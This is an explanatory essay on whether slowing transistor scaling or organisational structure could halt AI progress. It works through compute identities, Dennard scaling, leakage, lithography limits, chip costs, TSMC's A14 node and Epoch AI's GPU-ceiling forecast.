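# Whether hardware scaling limits or organisational design constraints could halt AI progress

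## The question and the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) now mostly means computer programs that learn from data. Building a leading one takes an enormous amount of calculation on specialised chips, and a large organisation to design the program and run the chips. Two claims about the limits of AI start from these facts. The first is that AI has advanced because transistors, the electrical switches that make up chips, have steadily shrunk, and that it will stop advancing when they stop shrinking. The second is that organisations can build only systems that mirror their own structure, so the structure of a company or laboratory limits the AI it can make.

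The hardware claim rests on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Eric Holloway, an electrical and computer engineer, made the case in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (2019), a reply to Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a "singularity" in which AI improves itself without end. Holloway wrote that the basic methods of AI had hardly changed since the 1970s, but that data had become more plentiful and graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that perform one operation on many pieces of data at once) had made processing faster. He argued that software cannot add information to a dataset, so better AI needs more data, and where data are plentiful the bottleneck is processing speed. That speed depends on Moore's law, and transistors cannot shrink for ever. He concluded that at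 some point, perhaps soon, processors will stop improving, and AI will either stop improving too or yield ever smaller returns. Holloway called this point "peak AI", when further investment in improvement is no longer worthwhile.

He concluded that nature imposes a limit "insofar as AI advances have been due to Moore's law". In *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?*, a summary of the article for readers of the technology site Slashdot, johnnyb treated that condition as already met, with "Moore's Wall" bringing AI expansion "to a fast halt". Most of the argument depends on how much of AI's progress has been due to Moore's law, which is an empirical question.

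The step about information is weaker than it looks. Holloway relied on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which processing a dataset X cannot increase the information it carries about a quantity Y. The theorem is sound, but it concerns only how much information is present, not how much work it takes to extract. A set of axioms already settles every theorem that follows from it, so a proof adds no information in this sense, yet people have spent centuries looking for some proofs.

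People also use "Moore's law" in three senses, which the Soft Machines blog post *Moore's Law, past and future* distinguishes: growth in the number of transistors on a chip, growth in computing power generally, and accelerating technology. The post argues that the law has ended in the first sense, because transistor density has grown markedly more slowly since 2020. Computing power is still growing, but more of the growth now comes from software, specialised designs and packaging several chips together. Gordon Moore's original 1965 version was stricter still, since he counted transistors at the lowest price per transistor. That price stopped falling in 2011, according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*. Holloway used evidence about transistors to draw a conclusion about computing power, which now depends less on transistor density.

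Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node, such as the "2 nm" node of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The number once corresponded to a real length on the transistor, but it is now a marketing label and not a reliable guide to transistor size.

The organisational claim is older. Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that design organisations are "constrained" to produce designs that copy their own communication structures, a claim now known as Conway's law. The consultancy BRG applies the law to AI in *Why organizations build AI that looks like themselves*, with an example from office software. The finance team owns the pricing data, customer service owns the support tickets, and the AI sales assistant that ships can summarise deal notes and draft emails but has no access to the pricing data or the tickets. Neither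 Conway nor BRG concluded that AI progress must stop. That conclusion also requires the premise that general intelligence needs a design no workable organisation has the structure to produce, and neither of them argues for that premise.

### Slowdown, bound and halt

A slowdown lowers the rate of progress, a bound sets a level that progress cannot pass, and a halt brings the rate to about zero. Suppose some measure of AI starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 32 after five years, and then a constraint sets in. With a slowdown, the measure then doubles only every two years. With a bound of 100, it closes 30% of the remaining gap each year. With a halt, it stays at 32.

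| Year | No constraint | Slowdown | Bound at 100 | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 45 | 52 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 91 | 77 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 181 | 89 | 32 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 98 | 32 |

One year in, the bounded curve is ahead of the slowed one, so an observer who sees growth weaken in year 6 cannot tell which is under way. Yet the slowed curve reaches 1,024 five years late, while the bounded curve never reaches it. Where a bound lies matters as much as whether it exists. If some important threshold sat at 80, a ceiling of 100 would only delay reaching it by a couple of years.

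The threshold people usually have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions differ, and a system could meet one but not another. The AI company Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's description of this as AI whose intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

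### What AI can do in December 2026

A halt today would leave AI at a high and very uneven level. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two independent groups confirmed it within a day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* recounts that mathematicians had already solved hundreds of other long-open problems with AI since September. According to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has also led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90% of it.

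AI models are comparatively weak at judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports rapid gains in the capabilities relevant to AI research and development (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This performance is some way short of AGI as defined above.

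AI progress has been speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, began growing 90% faster in April 2024. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) covers METR's conclusion in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The constraints have not yet produced a visible slowdown in these measures.

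### Training compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, running or experimenting with AI. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers; FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. For a training run, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give an identity that needs only hardware details:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time**

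Peak FLOP/s is the speed in the chip's specification. Utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves. It falls below 100% because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. The same page estimates the compute for iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT. iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation. Multiplying these four numbers gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

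Newer chips have much higher peak speeds. The Nvidia B300 used in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, eighteen times the V100's. But the Beam team reached a steady utilisation of only 21% in the main phase of training, and averaged 18% when they included the warm-up after restarts. At 21%, each chip did roughly 13 times as much useful calculation per second as each of ImageGPT's V100s at their assumed 30%. This ratio is rough because the methods of counting differ a little, but it shows that comparing peak speeds alone overstates the gain.

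Training compute can also be calculated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, at least for models that use all their parameters on every token. The 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for iGPT-L would be enough to train a language model with a billion parameters on 1.35 trillion tokens. More compute makes it possible to train a larger model, use more training data, or do some of each.

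### Effective compute

Training compute leaves out improvements in method. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less calculation, and the usual way to count this is a second identity:

**effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Algorithmic efficiency is 1 in a chosen base year. Suppose a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP in that year, and better methods later produce an equally good model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Efficiency has then risen to 4, and a new run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. Effective compute is the amount of computation that base-year methods would have needed to match the new result.

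In practice nobody runs the old methods at that scale, so the figure is always an inference. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made an early estimate by comparing the compute used to train models in 2018 with the hypothetical compute needed to scale up 2012 models until they were as capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that the answer also depends on which model and test are used for the comparison, and that few researchers have tried to measure it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year.

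### When one factor stops growing

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too. A factor that stops growing contributes a growth rate of 1 and doesn't change the others. Epoch AI measured the rates for leading models, mostly from 2018 onwards. Chip speed rose by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips in a training run by 1.69, and the length of the run by 1.53. The product is 3.6 a year, a little under the 4.2 that Epoch AI found when it measured training compute directly. The two figures differ because the data have gaps. The table combines these rates with the 2.8 for algorithms.

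| What stops growing | Training compute, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6× | 10× |
| Chip speed | 2.6× | 7.3× |
| Chip speed and length of runs | 1.7× | 4.8× |
| All hardware factors | 1× | 2.8× |
| All hardware factors and algorithms | 1× | 1× |

On a multiplicative scale, faster chips supplied about 27% of the growth in training compute and about 15% of the growth in effective compute, which quantifies Holloway's "insofar". These shares overstate Moore's law's contribution, since some of the gain in chip speed came from better design rather than smaller transistors. If chip speed stopped improving and nothing else changed, progress would slow.

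"Nothing else changed" is a large assumption. Some of the other factors have limits of their own. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so a run at 21% has less than a fivefold gain left. If a three-month training run lengthened by a factor of 1.53 every year, it would last more than two years after five years of growth, and few companies would wait that long for a model. The number of chips can keep rising as long as someone pays for them. In Penn Engineering's *Is Moore's Law Really Dead?*, Ben Lee, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts that data centres will sprawl if AI chips stop getting smaller, cooler and more efficient. His colleague André DeHon warns that only rich institutions could then afford the machines, though he also thinks that cheap transistors made engineers lazy and that scarcity would push them towards cleverer designs. So far the supply of chips is keeping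 up. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The factors also depend on each other. Researchers test new algorithms on the same chips that train the models, so a freeze in hardware would probably slow algorithmic progress too. The 2.8 in the fourth row of the table is therefore optimistic.

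Organisation affects the rates of growth, though it appears in neither identity. A badly coordinated laboratory may leave chips idle, or take longer to find and adopt better methods. Suppose poor coordination halved the pace of algorithmic progress, so that the compute needed for a given result halved every sixteen months instead of every eight. The yearly factor for algorithms would drop from 2.8 to 1.7, but effective compute would still grow about sixfold a year if hardware stayed on its present course. To halt progress by this route, organisational structure would have to stop the search for better methods altogether and also keep companies from buying more chips.

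## Why transistors have become harder to shrink

Shrinking transistors used to let chipmakers fit more of them on a chip and switch each one faster, without making the chip run hotter. The speed and heat benefits largely ended about twenty years ago. Chipmakers still fit more transistors on a chip with each process node, but density now grows at a fraction of its old rate.

A transistor lets current through a short channel of silicon or blocks it, depending on the voltage on an electrode called the gate. A thin insulating layer, the gate dielectric, separates the gate from the channel. Most of the difficulties come from making the channel shorter, the insulator thinner or the voltage lower.

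### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why smaller transistors need not make a chip hotter, and the rule now carries his name. The power a transistor uses in switching is

**P = C × V² × f**

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second.

Suppose engineers divide every length in a transistor by k. The gate's capacitance is proportional to its area, which falls by a factor of k², divided by the thickness of the insulator, which falls by a factor of k, so capacitance falls by a factor of k. If engineers also divide the voltage by k, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and electrons cross the shorter channel in 1/k of the time. The transistor can then switch k times as often. Its power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency,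 so it changes by a factor of (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, which is 1/k². Since k² of the new transistors fit where one used to, power per unit area does not change.

If the voltage stays fixed, each transistor's power changes by a factor of (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so it uses as much as before. Power per unit area then rises by a factor of k², or by a factor of k if the clock speed also stays fixed.

| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock speed rises | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
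|---|---|---|---|
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | k² | k² |
| Power per unit area | 1 | k² | k |
| Power per unit area after density has doubled five times | 1× | 32× | 5.7× |

The industry ran into this problem in the mid-2000s. Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014). Industry forecasters had expected processors at the 45 nm node to reach 10 GHz, but they ran at 3–4 GHz. Asterisk reports that clock speeds have been flat since 2004.

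Chipmakers responded by putting several processor cores on a chip and running each more slowly. Two cores at half the clock speed and 80% of the voltage can do the work of one fast core using 64% of the power (2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64), provided the work can be split evenly between them. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which is easy to split between cores. The end of rising clock speeds therefore hurt AI less than it hurt programs that must run one step after another.

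Transistor counts kept doubling for some time after this. In imec's *Vision technologies to extend semiconductor scaling*, An Steegen, then at the Belgian chip research centre, said that the industry had left its "happy scaling era" 10 to 12 years earlier and that each shrink brought diminishing returns, even though the number of transistors still doubled.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor leaks some current even when it is off. Heat gives electrons in the silicon a spread of energies, and a few have enough to get over the barrier that the gate creates. Raising the barrier by the thermal energy (Boltzmann's constant times temperature) cuts their number by a factor of e, about 2.7. Cutting it tenfold requires raising the barrier 2.3 times as much, which corresponds to 60 millivolts at room temperature. The gate can raise the barrier by no more than the voltage on it, so a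 conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage for every tenfold drop in leakage.

This figure depends on temperature, not size, so it stays the same when the transistor shrinks. A transistor that turns on at a threshold of 300 mV leaks 100,000 times less current with its gate at zero than it carries at the threshold. If engineers halve the threshold to 150 mV, the ratio drops to about 300, and the transistor leaks roughly 300 times as much as before. Across billions of transistors, that is a large and constant drain, even when the chip is idle.

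The threshold voltage also limits how far the supply voltage can fall. Markov explains that the supply must exceed the threshold by a margin for the circuit to be fast and reliable. By 2014 supply voltages had settled between 0.5 and 2 volts. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) lists industry targets of 0.65 volts for 2025 and 0.6 volts for both 2031 and 2037, a fall of 8% in twelve years.

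Supply voltage could still fall somewhat further. Markov puts the minimum at around 200 mV, which simple circuits already reach, and reports that circuits running near or below the threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy. But they are slower, so a designer would need more of them to do the same work in the same time.

### Loose and tight limits

Markov calls a limit loose if it lies far from anything engineers can build, and tight if real devices come close to it. Limits from fundamental physics can be too loose to show that Moore's law must end soon, though people often cite them as the reason. Two calculations from basic physical constants put its end 150 and 600 years away, while the industry's own estimate at the time was 10 to 20 years, on technological and economic grounds. Markov found that reasonably tight limits are rare, and that engineers often find ways around the ones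 they meet.

**Thermal noise.** Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Markov's upper figures for chips of his day were 100 watts and a billion logic gates. At three billion cycles a second, such a chip would use about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per gate per cycle. That is more than ten thousand times Landauer's minimum, so those chips were far from this limit.

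Heat also limits how short the gate can be, because random thermal motion can switch a small enough transistor on or off. Asterisk cites an estimate of 4–5 nm for the shortest workable gate and expects the industry to reach it by 2030. Industry targets for gate length are much longer, at 14 nm in 2025 and 12 nm in both 2031 and 2037. Asterisk's date may come from treating node names as gate lengths. A roadmap white paper covered in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* also expected channels to stop shrinking at about 12 nm, because of "worsening electrostatics". In a very short channel, the voltage at the far end interferes with the gate's control, and this limits shrinking at a much greater length than thermal noise does.

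**Tunnelling.** Electrons can pass through an insulator if it is thin enough, and the leakage grows roughly exponentially as the layer thins. Markov gives a gate dielectric thickness of 0.5 nm at the 22 nm node, which is a few atoms. Engineers responded with materials that give the same control in a thicker layer, and with fin-shaped transistors, in which the gate controls the channel from several sides. In the newest designs the gate surrounds the channel completely. There is almost no room left to reduce the thickness. Expressed as the equivalent layer of silicon dioxide, it falls from 0.6 nm in 2025 to 0.5 nm in 2031 under industry targets, then stays there.

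**Lithography.** Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. The usual measure is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in the finest repeating pattern. Levinson (2024), in *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography*, gives the formula:

**minimum half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture**

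The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, while k₁ depends on the process, and 0.3 is a demanding value for it. Current machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A larger numerical aperture or a shorter wavelength would print finer lines, but both tend to reduce the depth over which the image stays sharp.

| Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Minimum half-pitch | Depth of focus |
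|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 nm | 0.33 (current standard) | 12.3 nm | ±62 nm |
| 13.5 nm | 0.55 ("high-NA") | 7.4 nm | ±22 nm |
| 13.5 nm | 0.77 | 5.3 nm | ±11 nm |
| 6.7 nm | 0.55 | 3.6 nm | ±11 nm |

The bottom row is optimistic because known mirrors for 6.7 nm light work over such a narrow range of angles that the numerical aperture might not exceed 0.34, which would give a half-pitch of 5.9 nm.

Engineers have overcome this sort of limit before. Lasers with a wavelength of 193 nm should not have been able to print 65 nm features, yet chipmakers used them down to the 14 nm node by distorting the masks to cancel out the blur and by exposing a layer more than once. Markov commented that "some limits are formulated to be broken". The same techniques work with EUV, but fewer photons land on a smaller feature, so random variation causes more defects unless the light gets brighter. *Lithography*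 (2022), part of the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), calculates that the dose must rise by about 50% per node to keep the number of photon events per feature constant. Levinson estimates that running a one-kilowatt EUV source of the present type for a single machine would take 1.3 to 1.8 megawatts of electricity.

Markov estimates that atomic spacing would in principle allow about one device per nanometre along a line. Gates today are nearly 50 nm apart, but problems start long before the atomic limit, because a few missing atoms can change how a transistor behaves and no two transistors come out quite alike. The light-sensitive coating used in lithography has a similar problem. Levinson gives the spacing between molecules in one such material as 1.8 nm, while the roadmap's target for the accuracy of line edges is 0.8 nm from 2028. Laboratories can make far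 smaller devices, but mass-producing billions of them on a chip is harder. Asterisk mentions a team at Tsinghua University that reported a 0.34 nm transistor made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide.

The one limit Markov singles out as reasonably tight comes from the distance signals must travel, and has little to do with the transistor. Because signals travel at a finite speed, a signal on a flat chip can reach a number of units proportional to t² in t time steps. Each unit can do at most t steps of work in that time, so the whole chip does at most about t³. A job that needs T steps of work therefore takes at least on the order of the cube root of T time steps, however many units the chip has. For a trillion steps of work, that is 10,000 time steps. In three dimensions the bound becomes the fourth root, or 1,000. Wires also get slower relative to transistors with each generation, and Markov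 reports that 50–80% of the gates in high-performance chips only boosted signals along them. This limits how quickly a chip can finish one job, but not how many jobs it can do side by side.

### Slipping roadmaps

Past editions of the industry's roadmap show how far progress has fallen behind what engineers had planned. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS, 2015), the last edition under that name, set out a schedule for shrinking the half-pitch of the finest metal lines on logic chips. Seven years later, its successor, IRDS, gave much later dates for the same reductions.

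| Half-pitch on logic chips | Planned year, 2015 edition | Planned year, 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 2019 | 2022 |
| 10 nm | 2021 | 2025 |
| 8 nm | between 2021 and 2024 | 2028 |
| 6 nm | 2024 | not by 2037 |

In the 2022 edition, the half-pitch stays at 8 nm from 2028 to 2037. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) kept the same tables and projected a switch from shrinking devices to stacking them. An older imec roadmap, described in eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling*, showed the full pitch reaching its minimum of about 16 to 12 nm in 2030, or a half-pitch of 8 to 6 nm.

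Planned reductions in the distance between neighbouring gates, called the gate pitch, have slipped as well. Imec slides in Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* put it at 40–44 nm for the A14 generation and 36–40 nm from A7 onwards. The newer plan in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* puts it at 45 nm for A14, then at 42 nm from around 2030 until at least 2035.

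Density can still improve, because designers are also reducing the height of the standard cells from which they build circuits. Gate pitch times cell height roughly measures the area a piece of logic takes up. This area would fall from 48 × 132 nm at today's 2 nm generation to 39 × 50 nm in 2038, so density would rise by a factor of about 3.2 in thirteen years. That is 9.5% a year, or a doubling every seven or eight years.

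### Cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished silicon wafer divided by the number of transistors on it. If a new node raises transistor density by 25% and wafer cost by 30%, each transistor costs 4% more.

Asterisk's claim that the cost of transistors stopped falling with the 28 nm node in 2011 relies on data from the consultancy International Business Strategies. In that data, the cost has since risen to levels last seen around 2005, reaching $2.16 at 3 nm. Asterisk gives no unit, but the amount is presumably for a billion transistors, since *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel's essay for the OECD, puts a chip with a billion transistors at under $3.

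Most observers agree that shrinking transistors no longer makes chips cheaper, but they disagree about when that began. Kressel writes that unit costs "start to rise" at the most advanced nodes. The 2017 white paper covered by Design & Reuse held that shrinking was still cutting the cost of chips and would probably continue to do so until 2024. In New Electronics' *The big squeeze*, Paolo Gargini, who chairs the roadmap, saw some reason for optimism because an EUV machine can print in one pass what older machines would need four to print, at about half the overall cost. But EUV is also approaching the point where it needs several passes.

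G. Dan Hutcheson, a chip industry analyst, adopted the pessimistic view only recently. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) writes that the cost of processing a given area of wafer now rises faster than density. A single figure for all transistors also hides differences between parts of a chip, so SemiWiki models the costs of logic, memory and input-output circuits separately. The 2011 date is therefore uncertain, but the claim that shrinking no longer makes transistors much cheaper is well supported.

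AI companies still buy new chips at higher prices if the chips earn enough. Hutcheson reports that high-performance computing, largely for AI and data centres, made up 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. For these customers, a more expensive transistor can still be worth buying if it uses less power.

### On-chip memory

AI chips keep the data they are working on in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the same piece of silicon as the logic circuits that do the calculations. Each bit usually takes six transistors that must be closely matched, so small random differences between transistors make SRAM harder to shrink than logic.

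TSMC's SRAM cell takes up about 0.021 square micrometres on the N5, N3 and N2 nodes, according to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026). Schilling (2026), in *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, reports SRAM density gains of 6% and 11% for the two most recent generations. Both accounts could be right if TSMC kept the cell the same size and made the surrounding circuitry more compact.

Weak gains in memory density limit how much the whole chip can shrink. Suppose half of a chip's area is logic and half is SRAM, and a new node raises logic density by 50% and SRAM density by 6%. The same design would shrink only to 81% of its old area, and SRAM would fill 59% of the new chip.

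SRAM density should improve more with A14, TSMC's next full node. Schilling reports a 28% gain, while Comptoir Hardware reports that the cell will shrink to under 0.017 square micrometres, which would fit about 24% more cells into the same area. Schilling's three gains compound to about 51% between N5, which entered production in 2020, and A14, which is due in 2028, or roughly 5% a year.

### TSMC's A14 node

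TSMC's A14, a 1.4 nm-class node, is the best guide to the current pace because TSMC has published figures for it and chip designers can already start work. Mass production should begin in the second half of 2028, according to *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026). Schilling reports that A14 is about 25% denser than N2P, an improved version of the 2 nm node, and that it runs either 14% faster at the same power or on 23% less power at the same speed.

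Other published figures differ a little. TSMC (2025) announced up to 15% more speed or up to 30% less power, but it was comparing against the original N2, which is an easier comparison. Ohara (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*, tracks how the company's figures changed between presentations. The TSMC executive Kevin Zhang gave density gains of 23% for pure logic and 20% for a typical mixture of circuits in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025), and Shilov lists gains of 22% and 23% by other measures.

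| Source of the figures | Compared with | Density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, April 2025 | N2 | 20–23% more | up to 15% more | up to 30% less |
| TSMC slides of October 2025, in Ohara | N2 | not given | 16% more | 27% less |
| TSMC symposium of July 2026, in Ohara | N2 | 23% more | 15% more | 30% less |
| Schilling, 2026 | N2P | 25% more | 14% more | 23% less |

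N2 went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025, so A14 will arrive about three years later. A 25% gain over three years is 7.7% a year, which would double density in a little over nine years. At Zhang's figure of 20%, doubling would take more than eleven years. Doubling every two years requires growth of 41% a year, which would have made A14 2.8 times as dense as N2 instead of 1.25 times. Kressel's industry sources had predicted a doubling in ten years, which is close to the actual pace.

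The speed and power figures are alternatives, and the choice between them affects how much heat the chip produces. If designers keep the speed the same, each transistor uses 77% as much power as before and 1.25 times as many fit in the same area, so power per unit area falls by about 4%. If they take the extra speed, each transistor uses as much power as before, so power per unit area rises by 25%.

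### Is Moore's law dead?

After championing Moore's law for more than forty years, Hutcheson wrote in October 2025 that it is dead. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until 2039* calls the law "alive and kicking", disagreeing with pessimists such as Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hutcheson means that shrinking transistors no longer lowers cost, while PC Gamer's evidence is an imec roadmap that shows new nodes continuing to 2039.

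Forecasts of when transistors would stop shrinking have a poor record. According to Chojecki's *What Is Moore's Law?*, Robert Colwell, a former director at the US defence research agency DARPA, predicted that shrinking would end in 2020 at the 7 nm node, though he thought the industry might struggle to 5 nm in 2022. TSMC has since put 3 nm and 2 nm nodes into production. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) predicted that the basic dimensions of chips would stop shrinking around 2024, but they are still shrinking slowly.

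Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. The predicted 10 GHz processors and 6 nm half-pitch never arrived. The roadmap white paper that predicted an end in 2024 also predicted a gate pitch of 24 nm by then, but the gate pitch is still about twice that. More recently, TSMC's A16 node slipped to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). TSMC also doesn't plan to use high-NA machines before 2030, although IRDS had forecast that they might print the finest layers from 2025. Since the machines exist, cost is probably a larger obstacle than optics.

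Colwell correctly predicted that later nodes would bring smaller gains, although the date he gave was wrong. The failed predictions are a reason to distrust the next predicted end date, but they don't suggest a return to doubling every two years. Some dimensions, such as gate length and insulator thickness, are close to their minimum. Transistor density is still rising, but its yearly percentage growth is perhaps a fifth of what it used to be.

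A slowdown of this size would have a limited effect on AI. If chip speed grew only as fast as A14's density, by a factor of 1.08 a year, and the other factors in effective compute kept growing at the same rates, effective compute would still grow nearly eightfold a year instead of tenfold.

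## How AI chips kept improving as transistor scaling slowed

AI chips have improved much faster than transistors have shrunk. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, peaked at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. According to Nvidia's specifications, Rubin, its newest, peaks at 4,000 trillion, about 13 times as many. Transistor density rose only about 3.2-fold between the two chips. The area of silicon in each package also nearly doubled, and design changes and faster clocks together roughly doubled performance again. Programs that can use 4-bit numbers gain far more, because Rubin performs 35,000 trillion operations a second on those.

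How long chips can go on improving like this depends on which of these gains engineers can repeat.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a ceiling

In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated how fast a GPU could get before transistors stopped shrinking, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It measured performance as peak FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), long the standard precision for graphics.

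The first step was to find out which features of a GPU explain its speed. Epoch AI started with 21 candidates and kept six that correlated with speed, changed steadily over time and had a plausible causal role. Two of them, the number of cores and the size of the transistors, accounted for 95% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, and adding the others improved the fit very little. The fitted formula is

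**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(transistor size in nm)**

Doubling the number of cores is associated with an 89% rise in speed, and halving transistor size at the same number of cores is associated with a 32% rise. GPUs with smaller transistors also tend to have more cores, so Epoch AI warns against treating the two as separate causes. The formula does fairly well on Rubin, which came out long after the period the data cover. Rubin has 28,672 cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026), and TSMC makes it on a 3 nm node. The formula gives about 95 trillion FLOP/s, and the real figure is 130 trillion.

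In the second step, Epoch AI projected both features forward until each reached a limit. Transistor size had halved every 4.8 years and the number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years. Epoch AI set an absolute floor of about 0.7 nm for transistor size, which is the width of the fin in a prototype transistor from 2020 and not much wider than a silicon atom. Since heat or tunnelling could stop the shrinking earlier, the model draws the floor from a range that lies mostly between 0.7 and 3 nm, with a median of 1.5 nm.

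Once transistors reach their minimum size, a chip of the same area can hold more cores only if each core uses fewer transistors. The lowest figure for any GPU in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, while GPUs for AI used at least 2.4 million per core. Epoch AI guessed that the limit lies between these figures.

It then ran the projection 1,000 times with different values for the limits. In each run, growth slows when transistors stop shrinking and ends when cores cannot be made with fewer transistors. The median dates are 2030 for the slowdown and 2033 for the end of growth. Most runs reach their final speed between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

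The dates are less reliable than the physical reasoning behind them. The "transistor size" in the data is the name of the process node. Epoch AI justified this by showing that the names had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors, but they no longer do. When TSMC's A14 node arrives in 2028, its nominal size of 1.4 nm will be below the model's median floor, but its gates will still be about 45 nm apart. The model also assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at their old rate until they hit the floor. Shrinking has since slowed, which delays any final limit.

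The estimated ceiling also depends on which GPUs the projection uses. When Epoch AI repeated the projection for typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones, the limits moved to 2034 and 2039, and the maximum speed rose to between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The physical maximum should be the same for both, and Epoch AI regards the higher figure as an overestimate.

### Rubin against the ceiling

Rubin performs 130 trillion (1.3 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), just inside the range that Epoch AI predicted for the final limit. Rubin consists of two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, so each die performs only half of that. The forecast is still plausible for FP32.

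But AI developers now run most of their arithmetic with fewer bits per number, on circuits built to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Rubin is much faster at this kind of arithmetic.

| Number format | Bits | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Compared with FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 32 | 130 | 1× |
| TF32, matrix units | 19 | 2,000 | 15× |
| FP16, matrix units | 16 | 4,000 | 31× |
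| FP8, matrix units | 8 | 17,500 | 135× |
| NVFP4, matrix units | 4 | 35,000 | 269× |

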